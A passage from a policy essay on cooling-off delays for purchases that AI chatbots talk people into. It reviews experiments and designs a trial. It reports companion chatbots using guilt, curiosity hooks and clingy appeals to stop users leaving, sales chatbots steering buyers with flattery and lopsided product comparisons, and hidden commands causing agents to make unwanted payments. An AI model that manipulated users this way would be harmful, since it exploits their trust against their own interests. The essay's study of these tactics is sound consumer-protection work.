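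*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that virtual characters seemed less competent and less engaging when they took 6.5 seconds to reply than when they took 1.5 seconds. Users may accept a delay from an assistant working on a document but not from a character they are chatting with.

Waiting for an AI system can also make later delays feel longer. *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Yuanyuan Li and colleagues in which people imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for advice from a chatbot or a human. They could then take a $30 rebate immediately or $35 in four weeks. Those who had waited for the chatbot chose the immediate rebate more often and said four weeks felt further away. In a similar experiment with investment advice, the difference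 disappeared when the advice arrived instantly.

This matters if a law combines an in-chat pause with a waiting period. The pause might make the saver more impatient with the seven days that follow, and so more likely to look for a seller who would let her sign tonight. The effect also disappeared when the researchers gave a calendar date instead of a length of time, so the problem seems easy to fix. The company could tell her that she can sign on 17 October rather than in a week. The distortion might help her in one way, by making a five-year commitment to a fund feel longer. People who waited for a chatbot also preferred shorter car loans, apparently because the repayment period felt longer.

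### A warning before the chat

A warning takes seconds to read, so if it works as well as a pause, it takes much less of users' time. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning with 3,208 Americans who then discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The warning explained that such systems can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. It reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%, which was a modest reduction in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

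In the second of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this did not reduce persuasion any further. People's general trust in AI systems did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so the warning had not simply made them distrust chatbots.

The result is surprising given that a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. One possible reason is that people already have opinions about politics and feel free to keep them after a warning, while someone choosing between unfamiliar e-books has no existing opinion to keep. The saver is somewhere in between, because she knows little about the fund but can always leave her money where it is.

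Orchinik and Rand chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, and their measure does not distinguish good arguments from bad ones. The warning may therefore have made people more discerning, or just equally resistant to everything the chatbot wrote. Waiting periods have the same weakness when they reduce sales without improving the mix of buyers. A test of the saver's case would need to include both funds that suited the participants and funds that did not, and compare how much the warning put people off each kind.

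### Warnings during the chat

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings that appear at the moment of manipulation. In their study, 150 American participants used a partly scripted chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points the chatbot used a manipulative technique, such as flattery or a biased comparison, and participants then decided whether to follow its suggestion. A separate AI system monitored the conversation. When it detected a manipulative technique, an animated dog beside the chat barked and displayed a question for the participant to think about.

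The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 30:

| Protection | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative techniques before the chat | 60.0% |
| The same briefing, plus writing an example of one | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, with a compulsory written answer | 63.0% |

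Only the dismissible warning made a statistically significant difference. The researchers had predicted that the compulsory answer would protect people best, because it forced them to stop and think.

One of the ten decisions closely resembles the saver's. The chatbot praised one hotel as "a boutique gem" over two or three sentences and gave another a single plain sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more. Half of the unprotected group (15 people) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% (4 people) of the group that received dismissible warnings. With such small numbers, the exact size of the effect is very uncertain, but it is encouraging that a warning could counter a comparison that contained no obvious falsehood.

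The small sample makes the comparison between the two kinds of warning even less certain. People who had to write an answer followed steered suggestions at a rate 9.3 percentage points higher than those who could dismiss the warning. Judging by how much individuals varied, the true gap could be anything from about zero to nearly 20 points. So the experiment gives no good reason to think that compulsory answers help, but it doesn't establish that they do harm.

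If they do, the number of interruptions could be the reason. The monitor raised about 13 alarms in 28 messages, about four of them where the script contained no manipulation. Someone who has to write 13 replies to a cartoon dog may stop taking the replies seriously, and the system accepted any text. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also suggest that people who must explain themselves may start to justify what they were going to do anyway.

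Participants had little at stake, since nobody stayed in the worse hotel. They could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the group that resisted best did not flag significantly more than the others. So the warnings may have worked by making people less inclined to accept suggestions in general. That would protect the saver from a bad fund, but it might also put her off a good one.

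### Making people think first

Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the written answer to work because cognitive forcing had succeeded in earlier experiments. The technique comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains.

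Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report the best-known test with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They recruited about 200 people online and gave them advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In one "forcing" design, people had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and in another they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Together, the forcing designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than designs that only explained the AI's reasoning. This combined result doesn't isolate the effect of the 30-second wait.

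Participants disliked the designs that protected them. These designs also mainly helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking, and who probably need the help least. Later results have been mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments.

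These experiments differ from a sales conversation in two important ways. A person who gets one piece of advice and makes one decision needs to stop only once, whereas the saver reads a new argument every minute or so. And the AI in the 2021 experiment gave advice that was sometimes mistaken, but it did not argue for a product. If the saver pauses to think about an argument, the chatbot's next message can answer her doubts.

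A prompt may work better if it sends the saver to something she can check quickly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task unaided. The saver can quickly check her fund's exit charge, but not its likely performance over five years.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six ways of making a chatbot harder to use. Each of the 24 participants wrote short essays with all six. One version hid the answer and revealed it for only 15 seconds at a time. Another made people draft their own answer before the chatbot replied, and a third asked questions instead of giving answers. All six made the work more tiring than using an ordinary chatbot, and each took longer on average than writing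 without AI.

People used the extra effort differently depending on the design. The chatbot that only asked questions made some participants think harder about their essays, and they later remembered much more of what they had written. The version with the 15-second limit mostly made people concentrate on catching the text before it vanished. Some participants found ways around the obstacles. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, and one participant typed strings of repeated letters to reach the minimum. Chen and Gero had also considered a long wait for each answer but dropped the idea because it seemed out of proportion to a single message and likely to feel like a punishment.

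All six versions made people feel that the finished text was more their own. That is a benefit for a student's essay but could be a drawback for a purchase, because people defend decisions that feel like their own. If the chatbot makes the saver draft an investment plan before it recommends anything, and then fits its fund into her plan, she will have thought more than she would have otherwise, but she may also be less willing to cancel on day ten. Chen and Gero did not test persuasion, so this is a guess.

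In 2024 ShunYi Yeo and colleagues tested prompts that ask people to reflect before they post an opinion online, for example by imagining how someone else would see the issue. In their study of 120 people, the prompts improved the quality of what participants wrote. Better-argued comments are a good sign that people had thought about the issue, but the participants were not facing a skilled persuader, and people can also argue well for a choice that someone steered them into.

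### Short delays and reminders to stop

A pause might help simply by giving people a convenient moment to stop. The clearest evidence comes from phone apps. In 2023 David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen published a study of 280 people who used a program called one sec. When users try to open an app such as Instagram, one sec interrupts them for a few seconds and then asks whether they want to continue. Participants turned back in 36% of cases. In a second experiment, the researchers tested the parts of the interruption separately. The offer to turn back had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to reflect did not.

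These users had installed the program to spend less time on their phones, and they lost nothing by turning back, whereas the saver has not asked anyone to interrupt her. Still, the result suggests that a two-minute pause before the contract should end with a clear way out, such as a button that closes the offer, and that the button may matter more than the delay. The British rule for new crypto investors already requires such a choice.

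Laws on companion chatbots, such as California's, rely on periodic reminders, an even weaker form of interruption. No published trial seems to have tested whether such reminders make people stop or decide differently afterwards. The nearest study is *Safety Nudges* (2026), in which people used AI chatbots normally for a week while a tool recorded their use, then received safety messages during their conversations for another week. The researchers asked them whether the messages were relevant or disruptive, and whether they had used chatbots more or less than in the first week. This comparison can suggest whether people tolerate the messages, but use may differ between the two weeks for other reasons, and people may misjudge how much they used a chatbot.

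Research on computer security warnings gives some reason to doubt that reminders in AI conversations will work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that people stop noticing repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this down. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people were much more likely to disregard a warning that interrupted a task than one that came at a quieter moment. A reminder on a fixed timer will often interrupt a conversation. One that appeared when the user had just finished a topic, or was about to pay, would have a better chance of being heeded.

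### When the chatbot works against the pause

A reminder to take a break helps only if the user can leave, and some companion chatbots make leaving harder. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps, each after only four exchanges. Five of the apps answered with an emotional appeal 37.4% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, which shows that such appeals aren't an unavoidable result of the technology.

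To measure the effect of these appeals, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot wished them a peaceful day, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it tried to make them curious by saying it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt, pressure and a description of the chatbot grabbing the user's arm also kept people longer, but less effectively than curiosity.

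The researchers traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and found that about three-quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. One person told a chatbot that had described grabbing their arm that they might be back after eight that evening. They were in much the same position as buyers who are too embarrassed to ask a doorstep salesman to leave. This weakens the argument that a chatbot's customers can close the window without worrying about offending anyone.

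Some chatbots keep users engaged in less dramatic ways. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every message with another question, so the conversation never reached a natural stopping point. When one user left for school, his companion told him to come back that night and tell it about his day.

A sales chatbot could use the same methods against a cooling-off measure. If the saver typed that she wanted to sleep on it, the chatbot could reply that she ought to know one thing about the fund first. A compulsory break reminder would not prevent this, because the chatbot could respond to the reminder in the same way.

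Companies have some reason to avoid these tactics. In a final experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who encountered them felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot's messages were needy or coercive. But the appeal to curiosity, which kept people chatting longest, caused little resentment, and only 4% of those who replied to it reacted negatively.

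## Which decisions should wait, and who should impose the delay

A rule that delayed every purchase involving AI would delay much of ordinary shopping. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) cites a survey in which 63% of EU consumers used AI tools to compare offers and learn about products. Few of their purchases are risky enough to justify a week's wait, so legislators would need a test to identify those that are.

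### What should trigger a delay

Price is the easiest criterion to check, but £20,000 is all of the saver's savings and might be a small investment for a rich person. Singapore's banks partly avoid this problem by looking at the share of the account's balance being moved out. Companies can also get around a price threshold by splitting a sale. If the wait applied above £5,000, the chatbot could offer the saver five contracts of £4,000 each, so the rule would have to add up everything she bought from the company within, say, a month.

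Basing the delay on the cost of undoing a choice would give sellers a reason to lower that cost. The saver's contract would have to wait because leaving it costs £1,600. If the company dropped that charge for the first three months, it could sell to her immediately, and she could leave free of charge during that time if she changed her mind. Inertia might still keep her in the fund, and she would bear any fall in its price, but she would be better off than under the original contract.

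A third possible trigger is a paid interest behind the advice, which directly targets steered choices. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act includes this trigger for software that buys on a consumer's behalf. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a provider that is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had told the software to buy without asking. But the consumer could confirm within seconds, and the rule excludes financial services such as the saver's fund. A paid interest is also too broad a trigger on its own, because every company gains from selling its own products, including the £5 ones. And it would not have covered Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, since as far as we know nobody had paid for what ChatGPT told them.

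Using signs of distress to trigger a delay would catch more cases like theirs, but it would also produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 users are in serious distress, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of everyone else, it would flag 585 people, 495 of whom are not in serious distress. That might be acceptable for a one-night delay before a drastic step, but it would be hard to justify for a two-week delay. The company would also learn which users are frightened, and could exploit that if it had something to sell.

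For purchases, a delay seems most defensible when the persuader has a financial interest in the sale and the purchase either involves a large sum or is costly to get out of. This rule would cover a saver investing in a fund but not someone buying a blender.

### What should happen during the wait

The evidence doesn't support any particular number of days. An hour was enough for people to think through a tedious task, while opinions that a chatbot had changed were often still different weeks later. A few days should therefore be enough for the saver to calm down, read the contract and ask somebody, but nobody knows how long it takes for persuasion to wear off when it concerns a purchase. A week at least includes a weekend, when she might see her sister. The delay should start only when she has the full contract.

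At the end of the wait, the contract should lapse unless she confirms it. Confirming should take one tap, and her bank should send the reminder.

It is harder to decide whether the chatbot may talk to her during the delay. A complete ban would stop her from asking it about the exit charge. A narrower rule could let the chatbot answer her questions but forbid it to message her first or recommend the fund again. An auditor could easily see from the logs who started each conversation, but it would be much harder to tell whether a selective answer to a factual question was a sales pitch. The rule could instead require the company to move her to a version of the chatbot that isn't instructed to sell, which an auditor could check by reading its instructions.

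A waiver has a similar problem if the saver can give up the wait inside the chat, because the chatbot will try to persuade her to waive the wait as well as buy the fund. She should have to request the waiver elsewhere, such as through her bank. The man who had compared funds for three months would probably make that request.

### Who could impose it

| Who imposes the delay | What they know | What they can enforce | What they gain or lose |
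|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The conversation, if it happens in the developer's own app | A pause in the chat, or a block on buying through it | Loses fees when buyers drop out |
| Seller | The contract, and its own chatbot's instructions | Any delay in the sale | Loses sales, including profitable bad ones |
| Payment provider | The amount, the recipient and often the account's history | A hold on the money | Loses some fees, but may avoid refunds |
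| Legislators and regulators | Complaints, and whatever they order companies to hand over | The same rule for every company | No sales to lose, but the costs of enforcement and lobbying |

AI developers already ask users to confirm purchases. When OpenAI launched its checkout feature in ChatGPT, users had to confirm each step, Fintech News Singapore reported. OpenAI also said that its product rankings were unsponsored and did not favor shops offering the feature. Confirmation is a sensible safeguard against software ordering the wrong thing, but it offers little protection against persuasion, because someone the chatbot has just convinced will confirm.

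A developer that made its users wait would also lose money. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI planned to take a small fee from the shop on each purchase. If a delay reduced purchases by a fifth, as it may have done for GAP insurance in British car showrooms, income from those fees would fall by about a fifth, and some users would move to an assistant that let them buy at once. Developers also earn advertising income, which depends on sales. Citing OpenAI's announcements of January and March 2026, Figueroa (2026) notes in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* that advertisements now appear in the free versions of general-purpose chatbots, although companion apps have not fully adopted them.

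Payment providers can't see the chat, but they can block a payment whichever app the customer used. OpenAI's checkout already uses payment tokens, which are digital permissions to charge a customer, each limited to a particular shop and amount. Adding a start date seems a small step, and it would mean that a token the customer approves tonight couldn't be used until next week.

Whether payment providers want to delay payments depends on who bears the loss. British banks must refund most victims of authorised fraud, so they have a reason to hold suspicious payments. Card companies may have less reason to worry about AI agents. Chargeflow (2026), whose business is payment disputes, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make cardholders responsible for what an agent's provider does and add no new procedure for disputing it.

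The seller knows most about the deal but has the least reason to delay it. That leaves the law, but Chargeflow found none in force in the United States, the EU or Britain written specifically for purchases by AI agents. British regulators are applying existing rules, and in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), four of them announced a joint statement on how these rules apply to personal AI agents. Some existing duties are useful. For example, under British law, an assistant that finds a £200 coffee machine and offers to buy it must also tell the user about any right to cancel, according to CMS's *AI shopping agents*.

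A workable arrangement would have the law require the wait, the seller keep the offer open, and the payment provider hold the money. Developers would be better placed to handle pauses for distressed users, because they can see the conversation and often have nothing to sell in it. Since nobody knows how long the wait should be, the law could expire unless legislators renew it, as The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* proposes for any legislation on shopping agents.

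### Disclosure, bans and duties of loyalty

Disclosure takes users almost no time, but a skilled persuader can counteract it. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the labels did not clearly reduce steering, and the chatbots sometimes presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of its quality. Salvi and colleagues therefore call for changes to the system, such as separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors inspect chatbots' instructions, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use.

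Figueroa makes a related proposal that companies offering companion chatbots be required to keep commercial and personal conversation separate, with no undisclosed promotion in personal conversation. In one example, a user confides that they feel insecure, and the chatbot responds with sympathy and recommends a beauty product. A waiting period would do little here, because this kind of harm builds up through many small purchases, each too cheap to trigger a delay based on price.

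Bans on particular techniques have stronger penalties behind them. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover and extend the blacklist of deceptive designs without a new law, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. But it is hard to see how a blacklist could forbid the dull sentences about rival books that helped steer readers in the bookshop.

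A duty of loyalty would require an assistant to put its user's interests first. Busch suggests "loyalty by design" obligations for companies that provide AI agents, and transparency about their commercial relationships. Legal 500 points out that the proposed EU rule on paid interests would have a similar effect. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own within its instructions, while one funded by commissions would have to ask the user before each purchase. OpenAI's fee from shops would presumably count as a commission. Such a rule goes further than a delay because it gives companies a reason to stop taking the payments that cause the steering.

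A duty of loyalty to the user suits general-purpose assistants, which people consult as advisers. But it is an odd thing to demand of a company's own sales chatbot, just as nobody expects a car dealer to recommend a competitor. A delay suits sales chatbots better, and it can protect a buyer even before an auditor has read the chatbot's instructions.

### Objections and replies

An adult who wants to buy the fund tonight can fairly object to a delay because it's her own money. One reply is to let people choose their delays in advance. Under the Digital Fairness Act, users of a buying agent would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. A further setting could add time, so that nothing over £500 goes through until the next day. If the saver chose that setting on a quiet Sunday, the delay on Thursday evening would be her own decision.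 Some of the newspaper readers anticipated their own inertia, which suggests that some people would use it. But Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the proposal for leaving too much to users, and the people most at risk might never open the settings, so there is still reason to keep a compulsory wait for a few dangerous products.

Delays also hold up good decisions. Suppose the fund suits the saver and earns 3 percentage points a year more than her savings account. A week's wait then costs her about £11.50, so the rule is worthwhile if it spares more than about one buyer in 140 the £1,600 exit charge. The case for the rule is much weaker if people forget to confirm, because a buyer suited to the fund who never comes back loses about £600 a year. Reminding buyers and letting them confirm with a single tap therefore matter more than whether the wait lasts five days or seven.

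Some purchases can't wait. Someone who has just bought a used car, for example, needs insurance before driving it home. Legislators should exempt such products by type, because if sellers could get an exemption by calling a sale urgent, they would have another reason to invent urgency.

Delays also burden some people more than others, as the extra clinic visits required by some abortion laws showed. A waiver could add to this inequality if people had to pay an independent adviser to get one, because those who couldn't afford the fee would still have to wait. Letting buyers request a waiver through their bank for free would avoid this, provided they could do so outside working hours.

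The delay should apply to taking on a costly commitment, and never to leaving one or seeking help. A chatbot may be right when it persuades someone to see a doctor about chest pain or close a betting account, and a delay in either case could do serious harm. Monthly donations could also go ahead at once if the donor can stop them easily.

A company can get around a ban on contacting the saver by showing her advertisements all week, or by paying the general-purpose assistant she consults to praise the fund. The ban should therefore cover any promotion the company pays for. If the company broke the ban, the saver could gain several extra months to cancel, much as Australian buyers do when a doorstep seller breaks the rules. The ban would still let her read enthusiastic posts by strangers, as any reasonable rule would.

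A different problem arises when an AI agent does the buying, because software has no emotions for a delay to calm. Busch thinks agents are probably immune to emotional advertising and may resist countdown timers, though the evidence is unsettled, and warns that hidden commands could cause them to make unwanted payments. A delay helps only if a person reviews the purchase before the delay ends. Busch suggests mandatory "circuit-breakers", which would make the agent check with its user again above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. Checking before the purchase is better because the user may struggle to undo it later. S. 5051, a US bill, would let people appoint registered AI agents, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it doesn't settle when an agent's actions legally bind its user.

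The decision to give the agent its powers may be the one that most needs a delay. If a chatbot persuades the saver to let it manage her money without asking, she will never see the later choices. She should be able to lower the agent's spending limit immediately, but an increase should take effect only after a day. British gambling sites already have to treat deposit limits this way.

### Four decisions

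A £15-a-month subscription doesn't need a waiting period. Someone steered into one by a chatbot loses £15 if they cancel after a month, but £360 if they forget about it for two years. Most of the loss comes from forgetting to cancel, so it is more useful to ask customers again when a trial ends or a contract renews. Busch raises the idea of a "withdrawal API", a standard channel that would let a customer's AI agent cancel without finding a button on a web page. An agent that checked every month which subscriptions its user still used might save more money than a longer cancellation period.

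**A large investment.** The saver's purchase should wait because the seller has a financial interest in it, the price is high, and leaving the fund is expensive. The company would keep the contract open for a week, and her bank would release the money only after she confirmed the purchase, at that day's price. The rule should cover every long-term investment with an exit charge that companies sell online to ordinary savers. If it covered only sales completed in a chat, a company could use a chatbot to persuade her and then send her to a web form to sign. The broader rule would also delay people who never spoke to a chatbot, which is a real drawback, though a small one for most of them. Neither version would stop her from buying an unsuitable fund if she still wanted it after a week.

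A delay is too weak a safeguard for consent to a medical trial if the AI system is trying to persuade. *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (Bard, 2023) argues that the United States should ban persuasive AI from the process of obtaining consent for research on people. Ethics boards have to approve the materials that researchers show to possible participants, but they can't approve in advance what a system will tell each person if it adapts during the conversation. The system might also imitate the face and voice of someone the patient trusts. Bard adds that researchers run trials to gain knowledge, not to serve the participants' interests, and that drug companies are under heavy pressure to recruit.

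A week's wait would not give the ethics board anything to review. It would also shut out patients who must start treatment within hours, such as those who have just had a stroke. Participants can normally leave a trial whenever they like, but leaving doesn't undo an operation. Bard's ban therefore seems right for systems that try to recruit patients. The ban need not cover a system that only explains a text the board has approved. Patients who use such a system should still have a night to talk to their own doctor if their illness allows it.

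For a vote, any delay has to come before election day, and stopping assistants from discussing the parties for a short time would achieve little. Under the three patterns of fading estimated for the saver, between 84% and 99% of a chatbot's effect would remain after one day. A longer ban would keep voters from asking about the parties when they most want to know. Salvi and colleagues warn that companies could secretly steer people in politics as well as in shopping, and their proposal to separate advice from paid interests would suit elections better than a delay. Voters could then still ask an assistant to compare two housing policies on the morning of the election, provided nobody had paid to influence the answer.

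## How to test whether a delay works

No published study seems to have made people wait before a real purchase that an AI system had talked them into. The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues would need only a few changes to include such a wait.

### The basic trial

Participants chat about a catalogue set up like the bookshop's and receive whatever they choose. Half of them meet the neutral chatbot, and half meet one that steers them towards the sponsored products. When the chat ends, a computer assigns each person at random to one of four timings:

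| Timing | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Now | Chooses at once, and the choice is final |
| After 24 hours | Sees all the products and terms, then chooses the next day |
| After 7 days | Sees all the products and terms, then chooses a week later |
| Now, with a right to cancel | Chooses at once, but can exchange the product for any other, or for its price, within 7 days |

The trial pairs each of two chatbots with each of four timings, making eight groups. Neither the participant nor the chatbot is told the timing before the chat ends, so it can't affect what either writes. This isolates the effect of timing but is slightly unrealistic, because a company would know the law and could adapt its chatbot's pitch to it. A later trial could tell the chatbot the rule in advance.

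Participants who have to wait should not name a favourite before the wait, because they would then have a decision to defend. They should also be free to look things up. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to search the web for information about the books. That made sense for a single session, but in a trial of waiting the same rule would prevent much of what a wait is for. On day seven, the researchers would ask all participants, including those whose choice was final from the start, what they had read and whom they had consulted.

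### Comparing two falls

If the share of people who choose a sponsored product falls from 61% to 51% when they wait a week, the wait may have weakened the steering, or it may have changed everyone's choices, steered or not. Comparing these results with those from the neutral chatbot helps to distinguish the two explanations. A useful delay reduces choices of the sponsored product more among people who were steered than among those who weren't, so the trial should test whether the two falls differ. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, because the effect of the wait depends on the chatbot.

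To establish an interaction, the trial has to test the difference between the falls with the two chatbots. Finding a statistically significant fall with one and a non-significant fall with the other isn't enough, because a fall of 10 points may pass the test and a fall of 6 points fail it, although the two hardly differ. The statistics blog Data Colada suggests that mistaking this pattern for an interaction explains why many interaction studies appear to succeed.

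Even a genuine difference can mislead. Here are three ways in which a week's wait could produce the same fall with the steering chatbot:

| What happens during the week | Steering chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Difference between the falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steering wears off for some people | 61% to 51% | 27% to 27% | 10 pp |
| About one buyer in six never comes back | 61% to 51% | 27% to 22.5% | About 5.5 pp |
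| About a quarter of people forget the chat and pick at random | 61% to 51% | 27% to 25% | About 8 pp |

If buyers fail to return, the wait removes the same share of them whatever the chatbot did. The steering chatbot's figure still falls further, because more of its users had chosen sponsored products. Researchers can detect this by checking whether purchases of unsponsored products also drop by a sixth, and can largely prevent it by paying people to come back. Random picking is harder to detect because it pulls both figures towards 20%, the share of products that are sponsored, which looks very much like fading persuasion. But people who pick at random get products that suit them less, so the trial also has to measure how well the products suit their buyers.

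### How many people the trial needs

By convention, a trial should have at most a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an 80% chance requires a true effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. For two groups with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each is

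*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To detect a fall from 61% to 51%, this gives 7.84 × (0.238 + 0.250) ÷ 0.01, or about 380 people in each group.

The interaction involves four groups, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that their uncertainties add up. If the neutral chatbot's rate stays at 27%, each of its two groups adds 0.197 to the sum in brackets, which rises to 0.882. The trial then needs about 690 people in each group. If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 860 people per group (690 ÷ 0.8), or almost 6,900 across all eight groups.

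Ten points may be an optimistic target. In the bookshop, the steering chatbot's figure was 34 points above the neutral one's. If that gap followed one of the three patterns of fading opinion estimated for the saver, it would shrink by about 1, 6.5 or 17 points in a week. With 690 people in each group, the trial would almost certainly detect a reduction of 17 points and miss one of 1 point. It would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting a reduction of 6.5 points, and doing so reliably would take about 1,630 people in each group. The group size needed also doubles, to about 1,390, if waiting cuts the neutral chatbot's figure by 3 points, because the difference to detect is then only 7 points.

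A trial that is too small can do harm, because any significant result it finds is usually exaggerated. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 recent psychology studies and found that the median study had only an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of typical size. In an example from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, a study has a 10% chance of finding a significant result, and its significant estimates average more than three times the true effect. A legislator who trusted such an estimate might impose a week's wait that brings less than a third of the expected benefit.

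If money is short, the researchers should test fewer timings and keep the groups large. A study with two chatbots and two timings, now and after seven days, would need about 3,440 people and could still answer the main question. Whichever version they run, they should publish a plan beforehand that lists the seven-day comparison as the main test. Testing all three alternatives to choosing now would raise the risk of at least one false positive to as much as 15%.

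### Separating reflection from inertia

People in the basic trial who wait must make a choice, but a law also has to specify what happens to buyers who do nothing. In Harrison's experiment with the small gamble, the result depended almost entirely on what happened when people didn't respond. To measure that effect here, the trial could add groups who choose a product immediately after the steering chat and receive an email a week later inviting them to confirm or withdraw. If they didn't reply, the choice would lapse for half of them and stand for the other half.

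Suppose 100 people in each half picked a sponsored product. In one half, people lose the product unless they confirm, and 50 confirm. In the other, they keep it unless they withdraw, and 10 withdraw, leaving 90 with the product. Roughly 50 in 100 want the product enough to reply, and 10 have changed their minds. The other 40 do nothing under either rule, so whether they get the product depends on the default.

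The researchers could find out what those 40 would prefer by paying people in a further group £2 each to reply, whatever their answer. If most of the silent people want the product, a confirm-later rule is cancelling purchases they would rather keep, and if most don't, a right to cancel is leaving them with purchases they don't want. About 200 people in each group should be enough to reliably detect a difference of 14 percentage points or more. Repeating the test with a neutral chatbot would show whether letting unconfirmed purchases lapse mainly removes those that a persuasive chatbot steered people into, or reduces purchases in general.

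### Talking to the AI during the wait

In the basic trial, the chatbot becomes unavailable when the chat ends, so people who wait a week do so without it. Three more groups would wait a week with access to a chatbot. The first could ask the steering chatbot questions, but it would never message them first. The second could also ask it questions, and it would message them on days two and five. The third could ask questions of a version with no instruction to sell. Comparing any of these groups with the one that waits without a chatbot requires about 475 recruits per group, allowing for dropouts. If 51% choose a sponsored product after a week without the chatbot and 61% after a week of messages, a law that delayed the sale without restricting the seller would achieve little.

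More contact with a bad adviser may not teach people to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI system. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently wrong system only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a consistently right one. Without that feedback, they followed the wrong system 48% of the time and the right one 38%, which was not a reliable difference. The saver would not find out within a week whether the advice about her fund was right.

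### When the persuasion is good for people

A delay might undo good advice as readily as bad. To test this, researchers should have a chatbot argue for the best option with some participants and for a worse one with others. The comparison is easiest when there is a right answer. For example, the researchers could offer five savings plans that each turn £20 into a fixed sum after 60 days but charge different fees.

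*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of contrast in a quiz that paid people for correct answers. People working alone got 70% right. Accuracy rose to 82% when an AI system argued for the right answers and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong ones.

If a week's wait halves both effects, accuracy falls from 82% to 76% among the well advised and rises from 55% to about 63% among the misled. Overall accuracy then improves by less than one point if the two kinds of conversation are equally common. A delay that weakens all persuasion equally helps little unless bad advice is more common than good advice or does more damage. A delay during which people check what they have heard could help the misled without making the well advised less accurate. Detecting the fall from 82% to 76% would take about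 720 people in each group, or 900 to allow for dropouts.

### What counts as a better choice

The most direct measure is whether people's choices match the ones they would make if fully informed. After recording everyone's final choice on day seven, the researchers would hand out a neutral comparison of the products, disclose which were sponsored, and let people choose again. A good delay rule would leave more people with a product they still wanted after seeing this information. However, people may keep a product only to be consistent, or drop it only because they resent the manipulation. The researchers could avoid both problems by giving the comparison to a separate group that had not used a chatbot, but that would only show whether the two groups chose a similar mix of products, not whether each person got the right one.

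If researchers ask buyers about regret a month after the purchase, their answers reflect what they have learned from using the product. But buyers tend to think well of what they own, and someone who never hears of a better fund has no reason to regret the one she chose.

A third option is to ask buyers the lowest price at which they would give the product up. To encourage honest answers, the researchers draw an offer at random and buy the product back if the offer meets or exceeds that price. Someone who would give up a £20 product for £3 probably had little use for it. However, owning a product raises the price people name, and so does persuasion that has not worn off. A buyer who still believes a false claim about a blender will therefore name a high price, and the test will not distinguish that buyer from a satisfied customer.

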